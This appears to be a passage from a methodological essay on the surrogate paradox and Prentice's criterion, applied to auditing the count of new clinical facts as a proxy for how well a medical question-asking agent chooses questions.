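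*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen if the treatment also causes harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

The same could happen to an agent trained to collect facts. In this hypothetical example, training raises the share of cases in which the agent gathers many facts from 50% to 90%, but the longer conversations also make it misinterpret more of what it is told.

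| | Accuracy with few facts | Accuracy with many facts | Cases with many facts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| After training | 40% | 60% | 90% | 58% |

The agent is 20 points more accurate when it has many facts, both before and after training. Training lowers its accuracy to 58%, but a tester who relied on the earlier figures would expect it to rise to 68%.

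The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for such cases in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes him, a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". His main criterion is that, once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. For the agent, this means

P(correct | facts gathered, training) = P(correct | facts gathered)

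The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the surrogate must change the average outcome. The example fails the main criterion because accuracy with many facts falls from 70% before training to 60% after. The equation has the same form as Yamin and colleagues' test for stated beliefs, in which a model's decision should add no information to its stated probability.

Prentice's criterion requires the surrogate to account for the whole effect of the treatment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis,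 counts the criterion as met if the treatment effect is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small study can meet that condition simply because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect. Reporting how much of the effect remains, with an interval, is more useful.

For agents, the choice of intervention also affects whether a proxy passes. Replacing one model with a better one usually improves both asking and updating, so even a perfect measure of asking would fail Prentice's criterion. Changing only the questions tests the measure more fairly.

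Testers can run an agent on the same simulated case before and after a change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In the invented example, the drop from 70% to 60% might be partly due to harder cases now reaching the group with many facts. Running every case with and without the change would show whether this had happened.

A successful test supports relying on a proxy only for the kind of change the tester made. For example, even if choosing better questions raises both EIG and the win rate, an agent trained to maximise EIG may not win more.

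### Auditing the fact count in MediQ

The number of new clinical facts in each patient reply is a simple proxy and a good one to audit. During reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues use it to track how well an agent chooses questions. The table compares the published evidence with what each step requires.

| Step | Published evidence | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| State the ability and use | Stated: the information gain of each question, followed during training | Which error would be worse |
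| Exact measure | None found | Small artificial cases with a known EIG for every question |
| Human judgment | None found | Blinded choices between questions by clinicians |
| Answerer, prompt and candidates | None found | Brief and talkative patients, and a second way of dividing records into facts |
| Prediction | Partial: correlation with reward for one 7-billion-parameter model | Other models, and controls for general ability and turns |
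| Intervention | Partial: "Unknown" in place of every reply | A change to the questions alone |

An exact comparison would probably confirm that the count gives broad requests too much credit for irrelevant facts. This error overstates the agent's ability, so it matters most if someone wants to certify the agent.

The evidence that the count predicts reward comes from the replay experiment, where the two were more closely related when a stronger model updated on the replies. This suggests that the count measures something useful. But all the questions came from one model, and the count and reward may be related because some cases have both a longer record and an easier diagnosis. Comparing several conversations about the same patient would rule out differences between cases as the explanation.

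The count stayed roughly flat while the reward rose during training. This isn't evidence that the count is a poor measure of asking, because an accurate measure would also have stayed flat if the agent had only learned to guess better. The test with "Unknown" replies suggests that this is what happened.

Replacing every reply with "Unknown" reduced the count of new facts to zero and also lowered accuracy, so the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction. But this only shows that the replies were useful. Using the count as a proxy also assumes that a reply with five new facts is more useful than one with three, which this test doesn't check.

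The count is therefore reasonable for spotting questions that produced no new information, and perhaps for tracking one agent over time with a fixed simulated patient. There is too little evidence to use it to compare models or certify an agent, and it is risky as a training reward because it favours broad requests.

The most useful next experiment would replace half of the agent's questions with questions that reveal just as many facts from the record, but facts irrelevant to the diagnosis. If accuracy falls while the number of facts stays the same, that number doesn't measure what makes a question useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 55%, a tester would need about 1,500 cases in each condition, or fewer if the agent attempts the same cases in both.
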